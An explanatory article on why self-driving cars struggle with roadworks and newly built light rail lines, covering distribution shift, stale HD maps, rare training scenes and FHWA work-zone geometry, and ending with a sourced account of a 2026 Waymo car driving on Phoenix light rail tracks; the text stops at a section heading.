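# How self-driving systems handle construction zones and newly built transit lines

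## How a self-driving car uses maps, sensors and training data

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. The software relies on current sensor readings, training on recordings of earlier driving and, in many cars, a detailed stored map. When a crew closes a lane or a city lays tracks along a street, the sensor readings change at once, but the map and training don't reflect the change until someone updates them. This mismatch causes much of the trouble that self-driving cars have with construction and new infrastructure.

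Many cars on sale steer themselves some of the time without being self-driving in this sense. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the industry's numbered levels, uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for features at Levels 3 to 5, which perform the complete driving task. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving still required constant supervision when *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) placed it between testing and full operation. The difference matters in construction zones because a driver can correct a driver-assistance system's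 mistake, while a robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat to do so.

An automated driving system is designed to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), which *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as the conditions in which designers mean a feature to function, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and hours. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) stresses that safety claims apply only within the ODD, and adds that the training data cover only part of it, with gaps. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the detector may still fail on that sign. Work zones can easily be in the same position as the rare European sign. If a company offers freeway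 rides and doesn't exclude roadworks, then freeway work zones are in its ODD, even if its software was trained on very few of them.

### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane city street has to turn left at the next junction, and a van is coming up in the middle lane. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules, and a high-definition (HD) map can supply data to each of them.

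A self-driving car first works out where it is and which way it points, a step called localisation. Satellite positioning is unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings, so the software matches live sensor data against mapped features such as kerbs, signs and lane markers. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says its cars work this way. The result has to be precise enough to identify which lane the car is in.

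Perception then turns the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of what is nearby, such as a van twenty metres behind the car and closing slowly. *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024) lists occlusion, limited range and poor weather as weaknesses of onboard sensing that a map can make up for. For example, if a lorry hides the lane line ahead, the map still shows where the line is.

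The car then predicts whether the van will hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. Vans mostly follow lanes, so the mapped lane layout rules out most physically possible paths. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits maps with a significant gain in accuracy for this reason, provided the car's location is measured precisely. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison in which systems with curated HD maps consistently did better than systems that built a map while driving or had none.

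The planning software chooses the car's path and speed. The map supplies the speed limit, the lane markings that show whether the car may cross into another lane, and the lane from which it can turn left. A controller then converts the path and speed into steering and braking.

The stored map holds more than geometry. No map format has become standard. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a Tsinghua scheme with seven layers, including roads, lanes, the connections between the two, and moving objects. Waymo (2020) made its maps by sending staff to drive each street in a sensor-equipped car, processing the lidar data into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signals, and testing the result before sharing it with the fleet. Some entries record only traffic rules. For example, Waymo's map includes San Francisco's "safety zones" beside bus and streetcar stops, where a driver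 generally may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph.

Suppose that a crew closed the middle lane this morning, just beyond the van. Localisation may still work well, since the kerbs have not moved. But the prediction module will show the van continuing straight, although the cones will force it to one side, possibly into the car's path, and the planning module will plot a path into the closed lane. The outdated map causes these errors in prediction and planning, but a mechanic would check localisation first.

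### Modular and end-to-end designs

The four-step chain lets engineers trace a fault to a module and repair it there. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this design. First, errors carry through the chain, so a misread traffic light leads to a bad plan. Second, each module passes on only the information its designers selected. An object detector typically outputs a box and a class name for each object and drops the rest of the scene. At roadworks, it may output fifteen boxes labeled "cone", but the system won't recognize a closed lane unless a later module detects that the cones form a line.

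An end-to-end model replaces the chain of separate stages with one neural network that goes from sensor data to a path or directly to the controls. An early example, ALVINN (1989), took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and produced a steering direction. Modern versions learn by imitating human drivers or by trial and reward, usually in simulation. Such a network can in principle use the whole arrangement of cones, because no earlier stage has discarded part of it. But its training data must include enough such arrangements, and engineers have difficulty finding out why it fails.

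Most current work falls between these poles. Ullrich and colleagues describe "modular end-to-end" designs, which keep recognisable modules but train them together, so that training on an error in the final path also corrects the perception that led to it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this type. Its components exchange learned numerical codes as well as explicit objects and road-graph elements (lanes and how they connect). A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists physical limits and traffic law among the criteria. The explicit road graph helps make this checking possible, but errors in the lane layout limit how reliable the check can be.

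Some developers leave out the stored map, which removes one source of out-of-date information. Their systems still depend on training data, which reflect how roads are usually laid out.

### Distribution shift

Write x for what the system takes in, such as a camera image, and y for the right response to it, such as the path to follow. The training data have some joint distribution P(x, y), which states how often each combination of input and right response turns up. Distribution shift means that

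P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that the training data and the data a model encounters in use follow the same distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats a gap between the two distributions as a direct threat to performance. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the change can occur in the inputs, P(x), or in how the outputs depend on the inputs, P(y | x).

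In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds the example of changing weather. A street looks different in the dark, but the correct path along it is the same. More data from the new conditions will usually help, and the old data are still correct.

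In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose a solid white line has meant "stay on this side" in every training example. If a crew then moves traffic half a lane to the left and leaves the old paint in place, the correct path crosses that line. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons work zones are hard, since the usual rules are often suspended and replaced by new ones that may also change over time. Training on more of the old data would make the problem worse in this case, because the old answers are now wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

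The mix of situations can also change while everything within each situation stays the same. During a city's paving season, for example, there may be five times as many work zones as the month before, even though they are no harder to drive through. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects measured performance. If P(c) is the probability of situation c and L(c) is the software's expected score in it, the average score is the sum of P(c) · L(c) over all situations. A change in P(c) can therefore change the average even when the software stays the same. In a made-up example, a car needs help 0.1 times per 100 miles on ordinary roads and 5 times per 100 miles in work zones. Its average is about 0.15 if work zones make up 1% of its miles, and about 0.35 if they make up 5%.

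Lu and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the test data. If cut-ins are twice as common in the target city as in the test data, each recorded cut-in counts double. The method requires that every kind of situation in the target city also occurs in the test data, so it can't account for a street layout that no test car has driven, because there are no records to reweight.

Real roadworks mix these kinds of shift. The cones look unfamiliar, the lane paint no longer means what it did, and such scenes are rarer in the training data than on the street. Ullrich and colleagues argue that recognising a shift matters more in practice than naming its type, because nobody can observe the full process that generates the data. That seems right for a car at speed, but the type still matters to engineers deciding afterwards what to fix, because collecting more of the same data corrects one kind of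 shift and makes another worse.

### The map as an input

A car with an HD map takes the map as a further input, m. The software uses it to estimate the actual layout and rules of the road through P(road | m), the probability of each possible road given what the map contains. Because the map nearly always matched the road during training, the software can learn to rely on it heavily, which is appropriate on most streets.

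Then the city rebuilds the street. The entry m is the same as before, and the road it used to describe has gone:

P_train(road | m) ≠ P_use(road | m).

This has the form of concept shift, with the map as the input whose meaning has changed, and it can happen even when every sensor is working.

It may seem that good sensors would simply override the map. Waymo calls its map a "prior", a term from probability theory for what one believes before looking, and Bayes' rule shows how a prior and an observation combine. If the sensor readings x depend only on the real road, then

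P(road | x, m) ∝ P(x | road) · P(road | m).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a car's sensor readings are 50 times more likely if the lane has moved than if it has not. If the software treats the map as right 999 times in 1,000, the probability that the lane has moved is still only about 5%. On a street under reconstruction, where the map might be right half the time, the same readings raise the probability to 98%. A neural network need not do this calculation explicitly, but one trained on well-mapped streets can acquire the same bias toward the map.

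The map also supplies some facts that the sensors can't. In an example from Waymo's 2020 account, a car nears a junction where the map shows a stop sign for traffic on the side street, so the software can expect a crossing vehicle to stop. If the sign is removed but the map isn't updated, the cameras and lidar still measure the crossing vehicle's position and speed correctly, but the software wrongly predicts that the vehicle will stop, at least until its speed shows that it won't. Outdated map entries are hardest to detect where the sensors are weakest, which is also where the map is most useful.

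Waymo said in 2020 that its cars compare sensor data with the map as they drive, reroute if necessary and share the change with the fleet. In 2026 it described the map as one more input, like a sensor, and said it was updated continuously. Sharing changes helps every later car, but the first car to arrive has to detect the mismatch by itself.

### Why rare situations count for so little

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error over the training examples, and each situation affects that average in proportion to how often it occurs. Difficult construction scenes are rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes in eleven categories, including construction. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total for all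 eleven categories together. This figure includes only scenes that passed a test of difficulty, not all driving that involves roadworks. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that work zones are common in routine driving.

If a type of scene makes up 0.03% of the training data, even an error 100 times the ordinary size on those scenes accounts for only about 3% of the average error. A small improvement on empty, well-marked streets can offset it. More driving within the same operational design domain (ODD) doesn't change the proportion of rare scenes, because each extra hour brings mostly common ones.

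Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, show that the problem goes beyond a small weight. Training estimates from a sample of n examples which way to adjust the parameters. Let ρ be the share of examples that bear on the rare event, and suppose that the ordinary ones contribute nothing on average. They still add noise. One can then estimate the adjustment from all examples, or set the ordinary ones to zero and use only the rare ones. Both estimates are right on average, but their variances satisfy

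variance(all examples) ≥ (1/ρ) · variance(rare examples only).

With ρ at one in a million, a value Liu and Feng use, a million times as much variance obscures the signal. At 0.03%, the factor is about 3,300. The result assumes that the squared size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether the example is rare. Liu and Feng consider this assumption most plausible early in training, so the exact factor is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

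The same failures are hard to see in test scores. If 10,000 test scenes are drawn at random from ordinary driving and three are difficult in this sense, software that fails only those three scores 99.97%. Software that passes every scene scores 100%, a difference that slightly rainier weather during testing could mask. Public data on work zones have also long been scarce. Ghosh and colleagues note that nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, contains only 19 driven sequences with work zones.

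The obvious remedy is to pick out the rare scenes and give them more weight in training, and the Waymo search produced a dataset for that purpose. Liu and Feng warn that the scenes must be chosen carefully. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses. Too much weight on rare scenes makes the software overestimate how often other road users do something dangerous, so it drives too cautiously in ordinary scenes.

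## What a work zone changes on the road

Before engineers can correct a map or pick out work-zone scenes for training, they need a way to record what a crew has changed on a road. They can simply list the differences between the mapped road and the current one. Each entry gives the place, its old and new states, and when the change begins and ends. If a crew closes the right-hand lane of a freeway overnight, one entry might be "right lane, 0.6 miles: open before, closed now, 9 pm to 5 am". Other entries would cover the cones, the lower speed limit, the signs and the workers. The list leaves out everything that hasn't changed, such as the bridges and the other lanes, and the software can keep using the map for those.

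The US standard for signs, road markings and cones is the Federal Highway Administration's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. Under Part 6, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), a work zone begins at the first warning sign or the flashing lights of the first work vehicle, and ends at the "END ROAD WORK" sign or the last cone or other device. It has up to four areas. Signs in the advance warning area announce the work. In the transition area, cones, drums or other channelising devices move traffic out of its normal path, usually along a slanting row called a taper. The activity area contains the workers and machines, the lane left open for traffic and often an empty buffer. Drivers return to their usual lanes in the termination area.

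### What goes on the list

Objects are the easiest changes to see. Ghosh and colleagues sort them into fifteen categories, from cones and fences to work vehicles and police officers. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) drove a sensor-equipped car through a motorway construction site 6 to 7 km long. They labelled roughly 69,000 work-zone objects, almost as many as the 70,358 cars they labelled, counting each object and car again in every frame where it appeared.

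Lanes may narrow or shift, shoulders may become driving lanes, detours may be missing from the map, and ramps may move or cut through a long work zone (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *WZPlanner*). Crews may also change the surface by laying fresh asphalt, digging a hole or leaving a drop at the edge of the pavement.

Signs are harder to list because crews often choose them for a particular site. Ghosh and colleagues found signs meant only for pedestrians or delivery drivers, and others that make sense only alongside a second sign. Traffic rules may also change, with or without signs. The speed limit may fall, or traffic may have to use a lane normally used by oncoming vehicles. FHWA advises against lowering a limit by more than 10 mph unless the site requires it, because large reductions make speeds more uneven and crashes more likely. It also tells designers to assume that drivers slow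 down only when they clearly see a reason to. A self-driving car that obeys the new limit may therefore be slower than the traffic around it.

Work zones put people in unusual places. Workers stand beside moving traffic, and pedestrians who find the pavement closed may walk around the site in the road because, as FHWA notes, they are reluctant to go back to an earlier crossing. Vehicles also move differently. On the motorway site that Xie and colleagues recorded, vans averaged only 12 km/h by day, compared with about 67 km/h for the recording car, because the vans were construction vehicles that were parked or moving slowly. Software designed on the assumption that vans keep up with traffic would predict their movements badly.

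The times on the list vary widely. A concrete barrier may stand for months. Xie and colleagues recorded their site once by day and once by night, about a week apart, and found a slightly different layout the second time. They recorded one varied site in depth partly because a plan to visit many could have gone out of date before they finished. Ghosh and colleagues show a much faster change, in which a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" as a truck passes. A map update that takes a day could record the barrier but would be too slow for the worker's sign.

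### Why no two work zones are alike

Ghosh and colleagues give several reasons for this. The objects depend on the type, stage and location of the work, and even barriers and police cars differ in design from city to city. Signs are specific to the site. The arrangement of objects doesn't follow the usual layout of lanes, road and pavement, and the temporary rules can change during the work.

Standards reduce this variety only partly. Cones mean much the same thing across the country, but their exact arrangement varies from site to site. FHWA wants temporary routes to resemble normal roads as closely as possible and supplies dozens of drawings of typical layouts. But it also states that "Each TTC [temporary traffic control] zone is different" and tells planners to alter the drawings to fit the site. The manual's chapter on *Types of Temporary Traffic Control Zone Activities* allows fewer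 devices at simple sites and recommends additions at complex ones, including more cones at closer spacing.

The best way to group work zone layouts depends on who will use the grouping. FHWA classifies its typical layouts by the duration, location and type of work and by the type of highway, which suits a crew planning a site. A self-driving system needs a grouping based on what the car must do differently. In *Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones* (2025), Sahu, Su and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and Penn State proposed a taxonomy of scenarios and worked out what they require of a car's perception, routing, behaviour and path planning. They tested their methods on more than 20 scenarios that Pennsylvania's transport department had specified.

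In *WZPlanner*, Sahu and colleagues group their layouts into families: changes of one or more lanes, merges, exits, detours and forks. Layouts belong to the same family if they alter the drivable corridor in the same way and may call for similar behaviour, so guardrail repair and drain clearing fall into the same family if both close the right-hand lane.

Xie and colleagues use six layouts for highway work zones: closure of one lane, closure of several lanes, closure of half the road with two-way traffic on the rest, work in the middle of the road, a sideways lane shift, and work on the shoulder. They point out that the types overlap, since closing half the road also closes a lane. These names are convenient for counting test cases, but the list of differences is more useful for a site with a shifted lane, a closed exit and a lower speed limit, because it can include all three.

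### Which differences cause which shift

The table matches common entries on the list to the kinds of distribution shift. It applies to software that learned mainly from ordinary roads and uses a stored map.

| Difference | Example | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A barrier of an unfamiliar design | Covariate shift: the car must still avoid it |
| Surface | Fresh, darker asphalt | Covariate shift: the correct path is the same |
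| Lane geometry | Cones lead traffic across an old painted line | Concept shift: the line no longer marks the edge of the path |
| New signs | A detour sign with unfamiliar wording | Covariate shift: the sign looks new, but the car should obey it as usual |
| Old signs | An exit sign left uncovered at a closed ramp | Concept shift: the exit is no longer available |
| Rules | A 65 mph limit lowered to 55 mph | Concept shift in the map: the same entry now gives the wrong speed |
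| People | Workers on foot beside a freeway lane | Covariate shift if they only look unfamiliar, concept shift if they direct traffic |
| Duration | Many short jobs during the paving season | Change in the mix of situations |

Old paint beside new cones needs a closer look, because the answer depends on what counts as the input. Let p stand for a solid line on the car's left and c for cones that lead traffic across it. The probability that crossing the line is correct, given only the paint, is

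P(cross | p) = P(cross | p, c) · P(c | p) + P(cross | p, no c) · P(no c | p).

Suppose that cones of this sort accompany one such line in 1,000 in the training data, and that crossing the line is correct only when they are present. Then P(cross | p) is 0.001 in training but 1 at the work zone. This reversal of the correct response to the same line is an example of concept shift.

The full rule, P(cross | p, c), hasn't changed. Software that had learned to use paint and cones together would be receiving an uncommon input with a familiar answer, which is covariate shift. But software can get 999 of these 1,000 training cases right without learning anything about the cones. More work-zone data would help if the paint and the cones disagree in enough of the examples, because a row of cones along a painted line doesn't show the software which of the two to follow.

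FHWA generally advises crews to remove or cover signs and markings that conflict with the temporary path. For mobile, short-term and intermediate-term work, however, it accepts that some will stay visible and asks crews to add devices that emphasise the right path, so a conflict is not necessarily a crew's mistake. These shorter jobs are probably also the ones a map is least likely to include in time.

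Sometimes even the complete camera image doesn't show which path is correct. FHWA requires crews to remove devices as soon as practical once they are no longer needed, but a few cones forgotten on the shoulder look just like cones in use. A lorry ahead may also hide the sign that explains the layout. Xie and colleagues simulate this by placing a vehicle directly in front of the car in half of their work-zone scenarios. More examples of the same view can't fully solve such cases, because the view lacks the information needed to choose the correct path.

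### A freeway lane closure in numbers

Consider a closure of the right-hand lane, 12 ft wide, on a freeway with a 65 mph limit. FHWA calculates the taper length L in feet from the width W of the lane and the speed S in miles per hour:

L = W · S at 45 mph or more,

L = W · S² / 60 at 40 mph or less.

In these formulas, S can be the posted limit, the speed that 85% of drivers drove at or below in off-peak traffic before the work, or the speed that planners expect. The formulas are current as of the manual's latest revision, which took effect on 5 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no change to them.

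On a 65 mph road, the merging taper for a closed 12 ft lane should be at least 12 × 65 = 780 ft long. A car at that speed covers about 95 ft per second, so it passes the taper in 8.2 seconds. The time is the same at any speed from 45 mph up, because the taper's length is proportional to the speed. On a 30 mph street, a different formula gives a length of 180 ft, which a car passes in about 4 seconds.

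FHWA's recommended minimum spacing puts the three advance warning signs 5,140 ft, 2,500 ft and 1,000 ft before the taper, where the lane begins to close. A car at 65 mph passes the farthest sign about 54 seconds before the taper and the nearest about 10 seconds before it. An arrow board, a panel of yellow lights, should stand on the shoulder where the taper starts. The type intended for fast, busy roads must be legible from a mile away.

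FHWA reserves arrow boards for closed lanes and forbids their use for lane shifts, where the lane moves sideways but continues. The cones can look alike in both cases, but a car has to merge with traffic in the next lane at a closure and only has to follow its own lane sideways at a shift. A taper for a shift also needs only about half the length of one for a closure, or 390 ft in this case.

The manual's chapter on *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* recommends a maximum cone spacing, in feet, equal to the speed limit in mph in the taper and twice that beyond it. At the 65 mph limit here, that is 65 ft and 130 ft. At the maximum spacing, thirteen cones mark the taper, and the driver passes one about every 0.7 seconds. Some states call for closer spacing. The Washington Administrative Code's *Tapers* (2011) gives 40 ft in the taper and 80 ft beyond it for speeds of 50 to 70 mph, which would raise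 the number of cones in the taper to about twenty-one.

Four cars, each 16 ft long and 6.5 ft wide, would fit nose to tail in a single gap between cones in the taper, and eight would fit in a gap beyond the taper. A car that held its course through the taper would still hit six or seven cones, because each cone stands a foot farther into the lane than the one before.

To slip between two cones, the car has to move sideways by about its own width after its rear clears one cone and before its front reaches the next. In the taper it has 49 ft to do this, which it covers in half a second at 65 mph. Beyond the taper it has 114 ft, which takes 1.2 seconds at 65 mph but 3.1 seconds at 25 mph, so the manoeuvre is easy in slow traffic.

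The closed lane may also look drivable. FHWA allows for a buffer between the taper and the work, and suggests 645 ft at 65 mph. Workers should keep the buffer free of equipment and materials, so a car that enters it at that speed may have nearly seven seconds of empty road ahead. Software that treats the thirteen cones only as separate obstacles can find a clear path between them. To stay out of the lane, it has to recognise that the cones form a line that traffic may not cross. FHWA now includes driving automation systems among the operators for whom such devices may be intended, but the driver still has to apply the rule. Waymo's 2026 freeway recalls concern cars that drove between cones.

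### A moving convoy, a closed ramp and a city trench

A crew repainting lane lines may work from a convoy of slow vehicles. FHWA considers a stationary row of cones impracticable for mobile work, so the crew can use arrow boards, message signs and flashing lights on the vehicles instead. The map is wrong only around the convoy, but that stretch moves with it. If the convoy travels at 5 mph, for example, a position reported half an hour ago is off by 2.5 miles.

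A self-driving car might mistake the last vehicle for an ordinary slow lorry. This would often do little harm, since slowing down or changing lanes is a reasonable response to either. But the car also has to tell whether the arrow board is showing an arrow, which directs traffic into another lane, or the caution display that FHWA prescribes for work on the shoulder, which does not.

A full ramp closure may leave every freeway lane unchanged and remove only the connection from the right-hand lane to the ramp. If the car receives this information before the trip, its routing software deletes the connection and finds another route. Otherwise, the car may follow a correct lane line towards a row of barricades at freeway speed, with few places to stop.

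The Federal Highway Administration calls an alternative route a detour if it uses existing roads and a diversion if it uses a temporary road around the work. On a detour, a self-driving car can use its map again as soon as it has a new route. On a diversion, it may be driving on pavement that isn't on its map, so any new route through the mapped streets would be wrong.

A trench across half of a two-way city street changes many more things over a short distance. A flagger or temporary signal makes traffic from the two directions take turns in the remaining lane. The car must cross the centre line into a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic, which is another case of concept shift. It must also stay away from the hole and watch for pedestrians who have lost their usual path.

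The taper formula doesn't apply to this layout, for which FHWA recommends a taper of 50 to 100 ft with cones about 20 ft apart. Iowa's transport department explains that a longer taper would encourage drivers to go fast and change lanes early, possibly into opposing traffic. Software that learned to expect the long, gentle tapers used on freeways might recognise this one late.

Cars also get less warning on city streets than on freeways. For city streets, FHWA recommends that the distance in feet from the nearest sign to the work zone be four to eight times the speed limit in mph. At 25 mph this is 100 to 200 ft, or about 3 to 5 seconds of driving. FHWA lists a stopping distance of 155 ft at that speed, so a car that reacts only as it passes the sign can stop in time if the sign is 200 ft ahead of the work zone, but not if it is 100 ft ahead. On the freeway the car has far more time and fewer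 separate changes to understand, but a mistake there happens at a much higher speed.

### Standards in other countries

A self-driving car that handles American work zones well can't simply apply the same rules abroad, because warning signs differ. Xie and colleagues compare the published standards of six regions. American work-zone warning signs are orange diamonds with a black border. Australia uses yellow diamonds, and China uses yellow triangles with a black border. In much of western and southern Europe, the sign is a red-bordered triangle, and a yellow background shows that the hazard is temporary. Germany, Austria and Switzerland keep the usual white background even at roadworks. Software trained in France to recognize temporary signs by their yellow background would lack that cue in Germany.

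Most differences in the shape and colour of signs and cones are covariate shift. A car should respond the same way to a red cone and an orange one, and training examples from the new country should help. Differences in lane colour are harder to handle. Germany uses yellow for temporary lane lines, which override the remaining white lines. In the United States, a yellow centre line ordinarily separates traffic moving in opposite directions. A system trained there might therefore expect oncoming cars on the other side of a yellow line between two German motorway lanes going the same way.

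Xie and colleagues' simulator handles these differences with a region setting that replaces the layouts, signs and lane colours, and every scenario comes in left-handed and right-handed versions. The settings follow the published rules, but crews may not follow those rules exactly. Even within the United States, the national manual takes effect through the states, so a robotaxi company expanding into a new state has to check that state's version. FHWA gave the states two years from January 2024 to adopt the current edition.

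## What a new light rail line changes, and the Phoenix incident

A new light rail line changes a street permanently, unlike temporary roadworks. Light rail trains often run along ordinary streets, so cars share junctions and sometimes lanes with them. Building a line takes years, and the street's layout may change several times before it is final.

### How tracks change a street

The track can be reserved for trains or shared with cars. A reserved track often runs down the middle of the street between low kerbs, and cars cross it at junctions. A shared track lies in an ordinary traffic lane, and cars may drive along it. The rails can look much the same in both cases. Software trained in San Francisco, where cars drive over streetcar rails on many streets, could learn that rails are no reason to keep out of a lane, which is wrong for a reserved track. The change from shared to reserved track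 is concept shift if the software relies only on the rails, and covariate shift if it has also learned to use the kerbs, signs and paving that distinguish a reserved track.

A reserved track in the middle of a street takes width from the traffic lanes and cuts off most left turns. A driver who used to turn left into a car park halfway along the block now has to go on to the next junction and make a U-turn. On the map, each lost turn is a permanently deleted connection, whereas the closed freeway ramp described earlier was only deleted temporarily.

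Where left turns are still allowed, a train can approach from behind on the turning car's left. The junction therefore usually has a left-turn arrow that stays red while the train passes, even if the light for traffic going straight is green. Software that checks only for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left could miss a train coming from behind. The software also has to predict a train's movement differently from a lorry's, because a train can't steer and needs much longer to stop.

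Light rail trains have their own signals, which in the United States typically show white bars, vertical for "go" and horizontal for "stop". A self-driving car has to ignore these and obey the regular traffic lights. Some crossings also have flashing lights and gates. A map can record where a gate is, but the car has to use its sensors to detect whether the gate is down.

The stations and rebuilt pavement bring other changes. People cross the traffic lanes to reach platforms in the middle of the street. In Phoenix, the newest line brought bike lanes and shade structures, according to Mass Transit's *Valley Metro South Central Extension/Downtown Hub to open June 7* (2025). A bike lane along the kerb changes where a robotaxi can pull over to let a passenger out.

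### One strip of road, from first trench to first train

A hypothetical avenue runs north to south, with two lanes each way and a left-turn lane between them. The city wants two tracks in the middle. The table shows how the inside northbound lane changes through a plausible order of work.

| Stage | Use of the strip | Danger to a car that still treats it as a northbound lane |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Northbound traffic | None |
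| Crews move pipes and cables | Closed | A trench, machines and workers |
| Crews build the southbound track | Southbound traffic | A head-on collision |
| Crews build the northbound track | Closed | A trench, machines and workers |
| Test runs | Northbound trains without passengers | An occasional train from behind |
| Open line | Northbound trains | A train from behind every few minutes |

The strip changes use four times before the line opens to passengers. A map that is one stage behind is sometimes harmless. If it still shows the strip as closed when southbound traffic starts to use it, a northbound car correctly stays out. With a map from before the work, the same car would drive into oncoming traffic at that stage, and along the northbound track after the line opens.

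The opening date is also a poor guide to when a car has to start treating the strip as railway. Trains' *Phoenix light rail system opens 5.5-mile addition* (2025) shows a test train on the new Phoenix track before service began. Planned opening dates can be wrong by years. Mass Transit's preview of the line quotes an official who welcomed it in 2025 "instead of the originally planned 2034 opening date", so a map team that relied on the original plan would have expected trains nine years too late.

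### Permanent and temporary changes

A permanent change has to enter the map once. A temporary one has to enter it and later leave it, so it gives the map two chances to be wrong. Suppose a change lasts D hours, appears on the map a hours after it begins, and stays there for r hours after it ends. If a is less than D, then

hours wrong without the entry = D,

hours wrong with the entry = a + r.

Adding a temporary change to the map reduces how long the map is wrong only if the delays in adding and removing it total less than the time the change lasts. If a six-week construction stage is added a day late and removed a day late, the map is wrong for 48 hours instead of 1,008. If an eight-hour overnight closure takes four hours to add and a day to remove, the map is wrong for 28 hours instead of eight.

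However, an hour with a missing closure is more dangerous than an hour with a leftover one, because a missing closure can lead a car into a trench, while a leftover closure usually causes only a detour. If an hour of the missing entry is k times as harmful as an hour of the leftover one, the entry is worth adding when r < k(D − a). With k at 10, the overnight closure meets this condition, since 24 is less than 40.

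When the temporary layout opens a lane instead of closing one, removing its map entry promptly matters as much as adding it. In the table, southbound traffic borrows a northbound lane while crews build the southbound track. If the map still showed that lane as southbound in the next stage, when crews close it to build the northbound track, a southbound car could follow the map into a trench.

Engineers also need to account for permanent changes in the training data. Old recordings of the avenue show people driving on a strip now reserved for trains. These recordings remain valid examples if engineers pair each one with the map from when it was made, because that map matched the road. Pairing them with the new map would teach the software that people drive along tracks marked on the map. Recordings from the construction stages can still teach it about work zones in general, though they no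 longer describe this street.

### Phoenix, 7 January 2026

Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's public transport authority, began service on its 5.5-mile South Central extension on 7 June 2025, according to its announcement in Mass Transit, *Valley Metro celebrates opening of South Central light-rail extension* (2025). The City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Celebrates Opening of South Central Extension/Downtown Hub Light Rail Project* gives the same date. The extension runs south from downtown, mostly along Central Avenue, and made Valley Metro's light rail a 35-mile, two-line system.

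Exactly seven months later, at about 9 am on a Wednesday, a Valley Metro employee saw a driverless Waymo car on the northbound track near Central and Southern avenues. According to Valley Metro's account, quoted in InsideEVs' *Phoenix Customer Gets In Waymo. Then It Stops On Tracks*, the employee reported the car to the operations control centre, staff went to the scene, and someone contacted Waymo. Valley Metro said the scene was clear by 9:15.

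A bystander filmed part of the incident. According to InsideEVs, the video shows the passenger getting out of the car while it is standing on the track with a train approaching from behind. After a cut, the car drives along the track with its emergency lights on, stops, and then reverses towards a train. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes trains approaching from both directions. As described in these reports, the footage starts with the car already on the track, so it doesn't show how the car got there.

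AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026) records no collision or injury. It draws on one local news report, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Accounts differ on how much the car disrupted the trains. Police told reporters that they knew of no disruption and that the car had left before officers arrived, according to TMZ's *Waymo Car Drives Onto Train Tracks, Passenger Bails Out, on Video* (2026). Valley Metro said there were no significant delays, but it also said, in a statement quoted in SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks*, that northbound and southbound trains "exchanged passengers before reversing direction", meaning that passengers switched between trains stopped on either side of the obstruction.

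The timetable supports Valley Metro's version. Trains ran every 12 minutes on weekdays before 7 pm, so a blockage of nearly 15 minutes would have held up at least one in each direction. The operator also knows its train movements better than the police do. There was a short disruption, and "no reported disruption" may mean only that nobody had reported one to the police.

How the car left is less clear. MotorBiscuit writes that Waymo cleared a "stranded vehicle" from the track within 15 minutes, but according to police, the car was already gone. Both could be true if Waymo's staff guided it away. Boston 25 News' *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* reports that Andrew Maynard, a professor of emerging technology at Arizona State University, told the local station KPNX that Waymo has a team that can drive a car off the tracks manually or send it instructions. He was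 describing what he expected Waymo to do, and the press accounts don't establish which of these happened.

### Was the new track the cause?

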